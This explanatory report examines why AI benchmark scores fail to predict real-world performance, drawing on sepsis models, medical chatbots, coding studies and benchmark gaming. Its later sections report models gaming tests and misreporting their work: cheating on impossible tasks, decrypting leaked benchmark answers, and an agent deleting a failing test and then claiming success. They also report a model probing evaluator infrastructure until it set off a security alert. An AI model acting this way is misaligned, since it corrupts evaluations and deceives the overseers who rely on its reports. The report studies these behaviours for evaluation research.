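Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version no longer uses antibiotic orders in the way that had drawn criticism, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the systems, the researchers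 found the threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUCs are close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported for the new version, so this time the developer's figures were largely accurate. The new version also beat the old one at all four sites. But a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

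No site ran the new version without local tuning, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the tuning. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores at that point. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The old version had an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four sites, so the poor result of 2021 did not apply everywhere. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version for live predictions, and more than 100 still had the original.

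### Change over time

A system that works well when a hospital installs it can get worse without anyone touching it. Suppose that the clinic starts with one free-form letter in ten, and that their share rises by ten percentage points a year as practices abandon the old form. Using the same two accuracies as before:

| Year | Free-form letters | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 92.5% |
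| 1 | 20% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 40% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 82.5% |

A gradual shift like this is called drift. The clinic's file would still contain a test score of 92.5 per cent, which was correct when the clinic measured it.

Real drift can be more abrupt. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied it using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. They could not obtain the commercial sepsis models of Epic and another company, Dascena, so they built substitutes from the kinds of data each company was known to use. Dascena's inputs were six vital signs and age, while Epic's were more than 40 features, including laboratory results, medication and diagnoses. For each set of inputs, the researchers trained a neural network and a simpler statistical model, logistic regression, on data from 2008 to 2010, then tested both on later patients. The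 table gives the AUCs.

| Substitute model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Dascena inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena inputs, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The neural network with Epic's inputs began as the best of the four and ended as the worst, barely better than chance. Much of the decline came from the hospital's switch in October 2015 to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes, which was not in the model's training data. When Yang and colleagues retrained the same network without the codes, which had added almost nothing to its original performance, its AUC fell only from 0.716 to 0.671.

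An ordinary test would have missed this. Developers commonly set aside a random sample of their records for testing, so the model is trained and tested on patients from the same years. Under that procedure, the network with Epic's inputs scored 0.787, the highest of the four. Training on older records and testing on newer ones would have revealed the weakness. But the study did not account for the possibility that a hospital would retrain its model as practice changes, and it tested substitutes rather than the companies' own products.

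The COVID-19 pandemic produced a faster change. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the original Epic model before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent in about six weeks. Total alerts rose by 43 per cent, even though the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

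The count doesn't show that the model had become less accurate, because the researchers didn't measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of the alerts may have been justified. Nurses had more alerts to answer whether or not the model had become less accurate.

### Other hospitals and other scanners

Medical imaging models have long tended to do worse on data from new sources. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) cites a 2022 review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, which found that 70 did worse on data from outside the original source. About a quarter did substantially worse. The other 16 did not do worse, so a drop in performance is likely but not inevitable.

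When a model performs worse at one hospital than at another, it is usually hard to tell why, because the patients, scanners and working habits all differ. Soliman therefore changed only the images. He ran a publicly available detection model on 21 chest CT scans containing 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. He then altered the same scans to imitate a lower radiation dose, which makes an image grainier, or thicker slices, which blur small details together.

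The model found 57 of the 126 nodules in the original scans, or 45 per cent. Adding noise reduced that to 52 or 53, and imitating 3-millimetre slices reduced it to 52. With imitated 5-millimetre slices, the model found only 33, or 26 per cent. The gap remained at every confidence threshold that Soliman tried, so a hospital could not have closed it by changing the threshold.

The study used 21 scans and one model, so it demonstrates a method rather than estimating what hospitals should expect. The alterations were also simulated, and real low-dose scans differ from ordinary ones in more than noise. The low starting figure is hard to interpret. Soliman attributes it to testing the model on outside data, but LUNA16, the benchmark the model was trained on, is drawn from the same public collection of scans. In one scan, the model found none of the ten nodules under any condition. Still, a hospital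 that uses thick slices could run this kind of check cheaply, without access to the scanner's raw data.

### Scores that fall while the ranking holds

The evidence so far is mostly about how accurate a system is. A developer choosing between two systems only needs to know which is better, and the system that does better on the test cases often still does better when the cases in use are different.

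The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019 researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that their models had become fitted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images as similar as possible to the original. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

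Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the new score was close to a straight-line function of the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The best model on the original set scored 82.9 per cent there and 72.2 per cent on the new set, where it ranked third, nearly tied with the leader. AlexNet, a much older model, ranked 64th on both.

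Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about a point in either direction. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, as the slope of 1.11 shows. They should have lost the most if models had become fitted to the old test, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. The remaining explanation was a difference in the images themselves. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Small choices about which images to accept had therefore lowered the best models' accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

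*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet scores are stronger evidence of which model is better than of a model's error rate. Models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on other image-classification benchmarks, but their scores differ between benchmarks.

Something similar holds for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tried to predict agents' results on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. When the agents used a harness that was not in the earlier data, the best predictions explained 65 per cent of the variation in scores, down from 90 per cent in the easiest setting. The predicted rankings stayed close to the true ones, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across all settings. Even in the worst case, the best method put about 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order.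 However, all the tasks came from the same benchmarks, so the study shows that rankings hold for new agents and new harnesses but does not test whether they hold for new kinds of work.

### Rankings that do not carry over

New kinds of work are a harder test. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, analysed a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. One track tested how agents planned their work, and the other how they carried it out. Teams could see their scores on eleven public scenarios while they worked. The organisers then tested each team's best entry on eleven hidden scenarios about types of equipment that had not appeared before.

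| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |

As with ImageNet, planning scores fell and the ranking was partly preserved. In execution, the average score was almost unchanged, but there was no detectable relationship between the public and hidden rankings. The team that led on the public scenarios solved eight of those eleven and five of the hidden ones, while two other teams went from five to seven.

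This is weak evidence that rankings of agents are unreliable in general. One scenario was worth nine points, and the thirteen execution teams had only five different public scores. Every entry also used the same language model, so the competitors may have been too similar for such a short test to separate. By contrast, the models tested on ImageNet scored from 21 to 83 per cent on thousands of images.

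In June 2026, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, used the competition to argue that leaderboards should stop ranking agents by their average score. They want the ranking to reflect predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between rank on the test and rank on new cases. They propose measuring it with held-out scenarios, with a different type of equipment, and with reworded requests or irrelevant details. Since a correlation describes a whole set of agents and not any one of them, the score they suggest for each agent takes a different form:

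score = α × average result − β × variation in rank across the new tests − γ × variation in results between tasks

An agent would lose points for being erratic. The paper acknowledges that it does not set the three weights or run the experiment. It also lists results that would count against its position, such as a correlation of 0.85 or more between old and new ranks in at least two of the three kinds of test. It gives a range of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and treats it as only suggestive. The paper wrongly cites the ImageNet rebuild as evidence that rankings do not hold under a modest shift. The rebuild found that they did.

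The proposal does address a real problem, because a ranking can carry over to one new setting but not to another. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) compared models that interpret video from a swallowed camera capsule. Their ranking on the original dataset closely matched their ranking on one outside dataset but only weakly matched their ranking on a second. One model ranked eighth on the original dataset and second on the first outside dataset, so a hospital that had shortlisted the top five from the original dataset would not have tried it.

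The ranking of systems is most likely to stay the same when the new cases are harder versions of the old ones and the systems differ widely in ability, as they did on ImageNet. It can easily change when the systems are nearly equal, or when each is better at a different kind of case, like the clinic's system and its rival. It can also change when one system depends on an input that later changes. The best of the four substitute sepsis models became the worst for this reason, and a hospital could not have foreseen it from their early scores alone.

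A stable ranking of models isn't enough to estimate harm, because error rates can rise even when the order stays the same. The model that ranked first on the original ImageNet test images was still among the best on the new ones, but its error rate rose from 17 to 28 per cent.

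## How do users and the surrounding system change the result?

The rheumatology clinic's test gives the system a finished letter and records the category it assigns. In everyday use, a general practitioner decides what to put in the letter, booking software passes it on, and a nurse acts on the category. A test of the model alone leaves out these steps, so patients may get worse or better care than expected from the score.

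Users change the result when they leave out information the model needs, ignore its good answers or accept its bad ones. The instructions, tools and harness around a model also change what it produces. Connections to other software let it take actions, such as issuing a refund, which can go wrong even when everything it writes is correct.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's own ability carries over to the people who use it. In this randomised University of Oxford study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February, 1,298 adults in the UK were asked to decide what to do about a medical problem.

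Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists into a reference standard.

Three groups of participants each used a different language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to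 the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action, which was only 43 per cent of the time overall.

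The middle row of the table helps to locate the problem. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time alone but 69 per cent of the time in conversation with participants, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the models' replies and the participants' final answers.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

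When the models suggested a correct condition, they usually suggested wrong ones too. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39 per cent were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The comparison favours the models in some ways. They received the whole scenario in writing, which no real patient could provide, and a list counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, which rewards long lists. The models were also much worse at judging urgency than at naming conditions. They averaged 56 per cent on the course of action, so there is a smaller gap to attribute to users, and for Llama 3 that gap could have been due to chance. The participants were also not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more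 carefully or might panic.

### Cheaper tests that missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60 per cent. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam scores and the users' results were largely unrelated. Some scenarios had only six or ten matching questions, so noise may have hidden a modest relationship. Even so, a developer could not have relied on the exam scores to find the scenarios that people would get wrong.

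Using a second language model to play the patient costs less than recruiting people, but it did not reproduce the results of real participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants in the same scenarios.

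These models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Later work shows large differences between systems. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that deal directly with patients, found that the weakest agent failed on clinical safety in about one case in six, roughly a hundred times as often as the safest ones. In some of these failures, the agent told patients to stop taking a medicine without advising them to check with a doctor first. Choosing a better model can prevent many such failures. But *PatientAgentBench* attributes most of the failure patterns it found to how an agent gathers context, confirms actions or communicates, so they can appear with different underlying models.

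New ways of communicating can introduce new failures. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) studied a system that talks to patients over live video. The system sometimes reported examination findings that it had inferred from the course of the conversation or the likely diagnosis rather than observed. A written exam question supplies the findings, so a model has no opportunity to make this mistake.

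### Accepting wrong answers

The Oxford participants often failed to use good suggestions. People can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, by accepting an automated system's wrong suggestions or overlooking problems it fails to flag. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

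The design of a screen can affect how many errors reach a patient. If a nurse can accept the system's category with one click but has to write a justification to change it, she will probably change fewer categories, including wrong ones. Too many alerts can instead lead people to stop using a system, as happened when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis alerts. Neither effect would change the model's benchmark score.

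### Experienced programmers with AI tools

Programming offers another comparison between what models do alone and what they do for their users. By early 2025, the best models could resolve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. A model resolves a problem if its code passes a set of automated tests. These scores made it reasonable to expect that AI tools would save programmers time.

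METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced developers working on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly assigned each of 246 real tasks to be done with or without AI tools. They measured the effect as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

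The developers had predicted that AI would cut their task times by 24 per cent, and economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger savings. After the study, the developers believed AI had cut their times by 20 per cent, but the measured times were 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. The result applied to developers working on large, demanding projects they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or to later models.

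It is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
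| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean AI saved time. Both later intervals include zero, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which the tools helped most. Other developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made the time spent on each task hard to record.

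Asking people how much they gain avoids these problems, but people can misjudge their gains, as the developers did in 2025. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI for tasks that it speeds up but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

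METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that a better model can help its users considerably more on a suitable task, but not how either group would have done without AI.

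Benchmark scores correctly showed that the models were improving, but they gave no indication that experienced developers in early 2025 would work more slowly with the tools than without them.

### Code that passes its tests

Part of the gap may come from how SWE-bench marks answers. In a real project, maintainers, who may be volunteers or employees, decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official version of the software. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

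Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted rate = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' automated test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points. The correct figure depends on whether the maintainers judged good AI code as harshly as good human code, which the study could not establish.

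Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not fix the original problem, even though they had passed the automated tests. The gap also seemed to widen over time, but that trend was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

The result depends on the whole set-up, including the harness. METR took all its code from runs with a single harness, and each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. A company could, for example, give the model the project's style guide, let it run the project's own checks and send it the reviewer's comments. Reviewers might then accept many more of the same model's changes, even though its published score would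 be the same. The surrounding software can also make a system worse. The chemistry assistant, for example, refused far fewer attacks than its model did alone.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study's acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. The benchmark is also much less trusted now. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended a replacement, citing flawed tests and leaked material.

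### From an invented fact to an invented refund

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, notes that a general chatbot that makes things up might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot with the same fault might invent a refund policy.

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, but its chatbot tells a customer that she has 90. A benchmark of general knowledge can catch wrong dates for battles but not this error, because it cannot contain the shop's policy. A model with an excellent score could still fail because the shop gave it an out-of-date document or the search tool retrieved the rules for another country. A weaker model might do well if the software always showed it the right paragraph. To find out whether the chatbot answers correctly, the shop has to ask it about the shop's own policy,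 in the words customers use, and check the answers against the current text.

More can go wrong if the chatbot can also issue refunds. It might pay the wrong amount, exceed its authority, or tell the customer that it has sent the money when it hasn't. The payment service might be offline or return a garbled reply. Even small failure rates add up when one task needs several steps. If the system has to find the order, read the policy, calculate the amount and make the payment, and each step works 98 per cent of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds in:

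0.98⁴ = 92 per cent of cases

Singapore AISI recommends testing the system through the same route its users take, and reproducing its real tools, filters and memory of past conversations as closely as possible. The test version has to be isolated from the live one so that the shop doesn't pay out real money for simulated refunds. Evaluators should also compare what the agent claims to have done with what it did. In the shop, that means checking the payment record as well as the chat, since a polite and accurate-sounding message may describe a refund that was never made.

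The surrounding software can also prevent harm. A payment service that rejects any refund larger than the original purchase limits the damage from a wrong calculation, however often the model makes one. Singapore AISI suggests listing the failures that are unacceptable regardless of overall performance, then fixing and retesting the system until they no longer occur. For a refund system, that list could include paying one customer's refund to another.

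### Harms that benchmarks missed

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that some problems appear only when people use a system. In the first, models trained further to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models. A company that made its chatbot friendlier and reran only its usual benchmarks would not detect the increase in errors.

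In the second, according to Bengio and colleagues, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous medical responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". This description matches an evaluation by Hippocratic AI, which makes an AI agent for healthcare. Bhimani (2025), writing as the company's chief medical officer, announced the method in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) counts 306,965 interactions and says they took place before the agent's release. Clinicians used the system and flagged anything that worried them, and its measured safety improved over four versions.

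If this is the study that Bengio and colleagues meant, the interactions were real conversations with clinicians but did not involve the care of real patients. The company was also testing its own product. Both studies are good evidence that benchmarks miss dangerous behaviour, but weaker evidence that such behaviour is found only after release, because researchers found it through an experiment in one case and a very large pre-release test in the other.

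Other problems appear in everyday use. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed doctors' feedback on software that drafts notes during real appointments, and found signs of safety problems. The sample was small and much of the feedback was unrelated to safety, so the study cannot show how common the problems were.

### When human checking makes the whole safer

The clinic's new system caught 88 per cent of emergencies in its test, so if 200 arrive in a year, it will miss about 24. Now suppose that a doctor reads every letter and can change the category. The number missed in the end is:

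missed by both = system's misses − misses the doctor corrects + emergencies the doctor wrongly downgrades

The result depends on how the doctor treats the system's suggestions, as these invented figures show:

| | Attentive doctor | Over-trusting doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the system misses | 24 | 24 |
| Misses the doctor corrects | 18 | 6 |
| Emergencies the doctor wrongly downgrades | 4 | 1 |
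| Emergencies missed in the end | 10 | 19 |
| Share caught | 95% | 90.5% |

The system alone fails the clinic's requirement of 95 per cent. The combination meets it with the attentive doctor but not with the over-trusting one. The clinic cannot calculate the second row from the model's and the doctor's separate accuracies alone, because the doctor may get the same letters wrong as the system.

Some live services rely on this kind of checking. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024) describes Mo, a chatbot that worked under doctors' supervision in an existing medical advice service. During a three-week trial, Mo handled 298 complete conversations, and general practitioners rated 95 per cent of them good or excellent. The trial had no comparison group in which Mo worked unsupervised, so we can't tell how much the doctors' supervision contributed to these ratings.

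METR's study provides more direct evidence that review stops faults. Its maintainers rejected code that had passed the automated tests but didn't solve the problem or broke something else. In a real project, each rejection would take somebody's time but keep the faulty code from reaching users. Review doesn't catch everything, though. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 changes by AI agents that popular open-source projects had merged. The odds that a change later needed fixing were 1.62 times as high as for human changes in the same projects over the same period. About 70 per cent of the fixes came from the agent that had made the original change.

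Adding a person can also make the result worse than if the model had worked alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. An organisation that relies on human checking therefore needs to measure how well the checking works. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether employees depend too heavily on an AI system. The clinic could run one by adding fictional letters with deliberately wrong categories to the doctor's queue and counting how many the doctor corrects.

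## What happens once developers and models respond to the test?

Once a benchmark helps decide which system a hospital buys or whether a company releases a model, developers have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen without anyone cheating. For example, the rheumatology clinic could inflate its own score by trying several versions of its instructions and keeping the one that scores best.

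### Choosing the best score also selects luck

Say the clinic tries each version on the same 150 tuning letters. Unknown to the staff, the versions are equally good, and each would sort 90 per cent of letters correctly in the long run. With 150 letters the standard error is about 2.4 points, so one version might score 87 per cent and another 93 purely by chance. The more versions the clinic tries, the luckier the winner is likely to be:

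| Versions tried | Average score of the winner | Winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 93% | 90% |
| 20 | 94% | 90% |
| 100 | 96% | 90% |

The table assumes that the versions make their mistakes independently. In practice they would tend to fail on the same letters, which would make the effect smaller.

Usually some versions really are better than others, so the winner's lead is part skill and part luck. On average:

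share of the lead that is real = variance of true accuracy ÷ (variance of true accuracy + variance from luck)

If the versions' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance is 4. Luck on a 150-letter test adds a variance of 6, so only 40 per cent of a version's lead over the average is real. A version that scores 95 per cent when the average is 90 probably has a true accuracy of about 92. With 1,500 letters, the variance from luck falls to 0.6, and 87 per cent of the lead is real.

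A final test on fresh letters removes the error, as long as the clinic doesn't also run every candidate on those letters and pick the best. Some companies did this with private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. Large tests are much harder to exploit this way, and Recht and colleagues found little sign of it on ImageNet.

### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also happen by accident. Researchers publish a benchmark, other people copy its questions into papers and blog posts, and developers later collect those pages when they gather training data from the web.

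Developers used to avoid the problem by testing a model on questions written after its training ended. That no longer works if the model can search the web during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers had leaked into papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model could come across them in its search results. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

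Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues that measured the effect. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a model- and dataset-sharing site that held some of the test data, some models did 15 per cent worse on benchmark questions.

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for the wording of the test. Many benchmark makers help by putting a "canary string", a unique run of characters, in their files. But a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't search a company's training data. Outsiders can instead compare a model's results on questions the developer has seen with its results on questions the developer hasn't seen.

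Epoch AI can make this comparison on FrontierMath because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to only part of it. On Tier 4, the hardest level, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. On the easier Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on the accessible problems, solving 52 per cent of them and 42 per cent of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are reassuring about gross contamination, but with so few held-out problems on Tier 4, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

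Keeping a test private makes leaks less likely, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, and many contained errors that Epoch AI corrected only in June 2026.

The alternative is to write new questions for each round, which is expensive. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, used ten problems in its third batch that October and brought thirty expert reviewers together for two days to grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra got 7 of the 10 right, two more than the OpenAI model got in the previous batch. But the two batches had different problems, so the gain may be partly because the new set was easier.

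### Passing without doing the task

A system can also score well on the test without doing the task. For example, the clinic might get its extra emergency letters from a hospital ward whose scanner prints its own header on every page. A system trained on these letters could find every emergency in the test by the header alone, and then miss emergencies in general practitioners' letters.

AI agents have many more opportunities to cheat on tests because they can act on the software around them. Reiter describes ImpossibleBench, which gives models programming tasks whose automated tests are wrong. For example, a test might require the same calculation to give both 4 and 5. A model can pass only by cheating, and GPT-5 did so in 76 per cent of cases.

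On ordinary tasks, evaluators have to find the cheating before they can decide how to score it. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those attempts:

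| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

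The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system within stated rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. A configuration mistake made one task impossible, and a model working on it tried so persistently to reach AISI's infrastructure that it set off a security alert.

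Asking the models afterwards is not much help, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but the reading takes time, and reviewers could miss a method they don't recognise.

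Agents also take shortcuts for real users, so not all of this is measurement noise. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe misreporting of success in around 2 per cent of 8,600 real programming sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. If a company discards cheating runs to get a cleaner capability score and does nothing else with them, it loses a warning about how the agent may behave at work.

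### When the leading scores converge

Saturation is the state in which leading systems score so near the top that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

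The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of at least 0.7 as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on one setting. Because some of the benchmarks are enormous, the formula treats a test of *n* questions as if it had only √n, which keeps size from dominating the results. If the best model scores 92 per cent on a 2,500-question test and the fifth best scores 90, the index is 0.88 (high saturation) when the test is treated as having 50 questions, but 0.002 (very low) when all 2,500 are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, although the benchmarks' order changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks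 compare in saturation than of how many are saturated.

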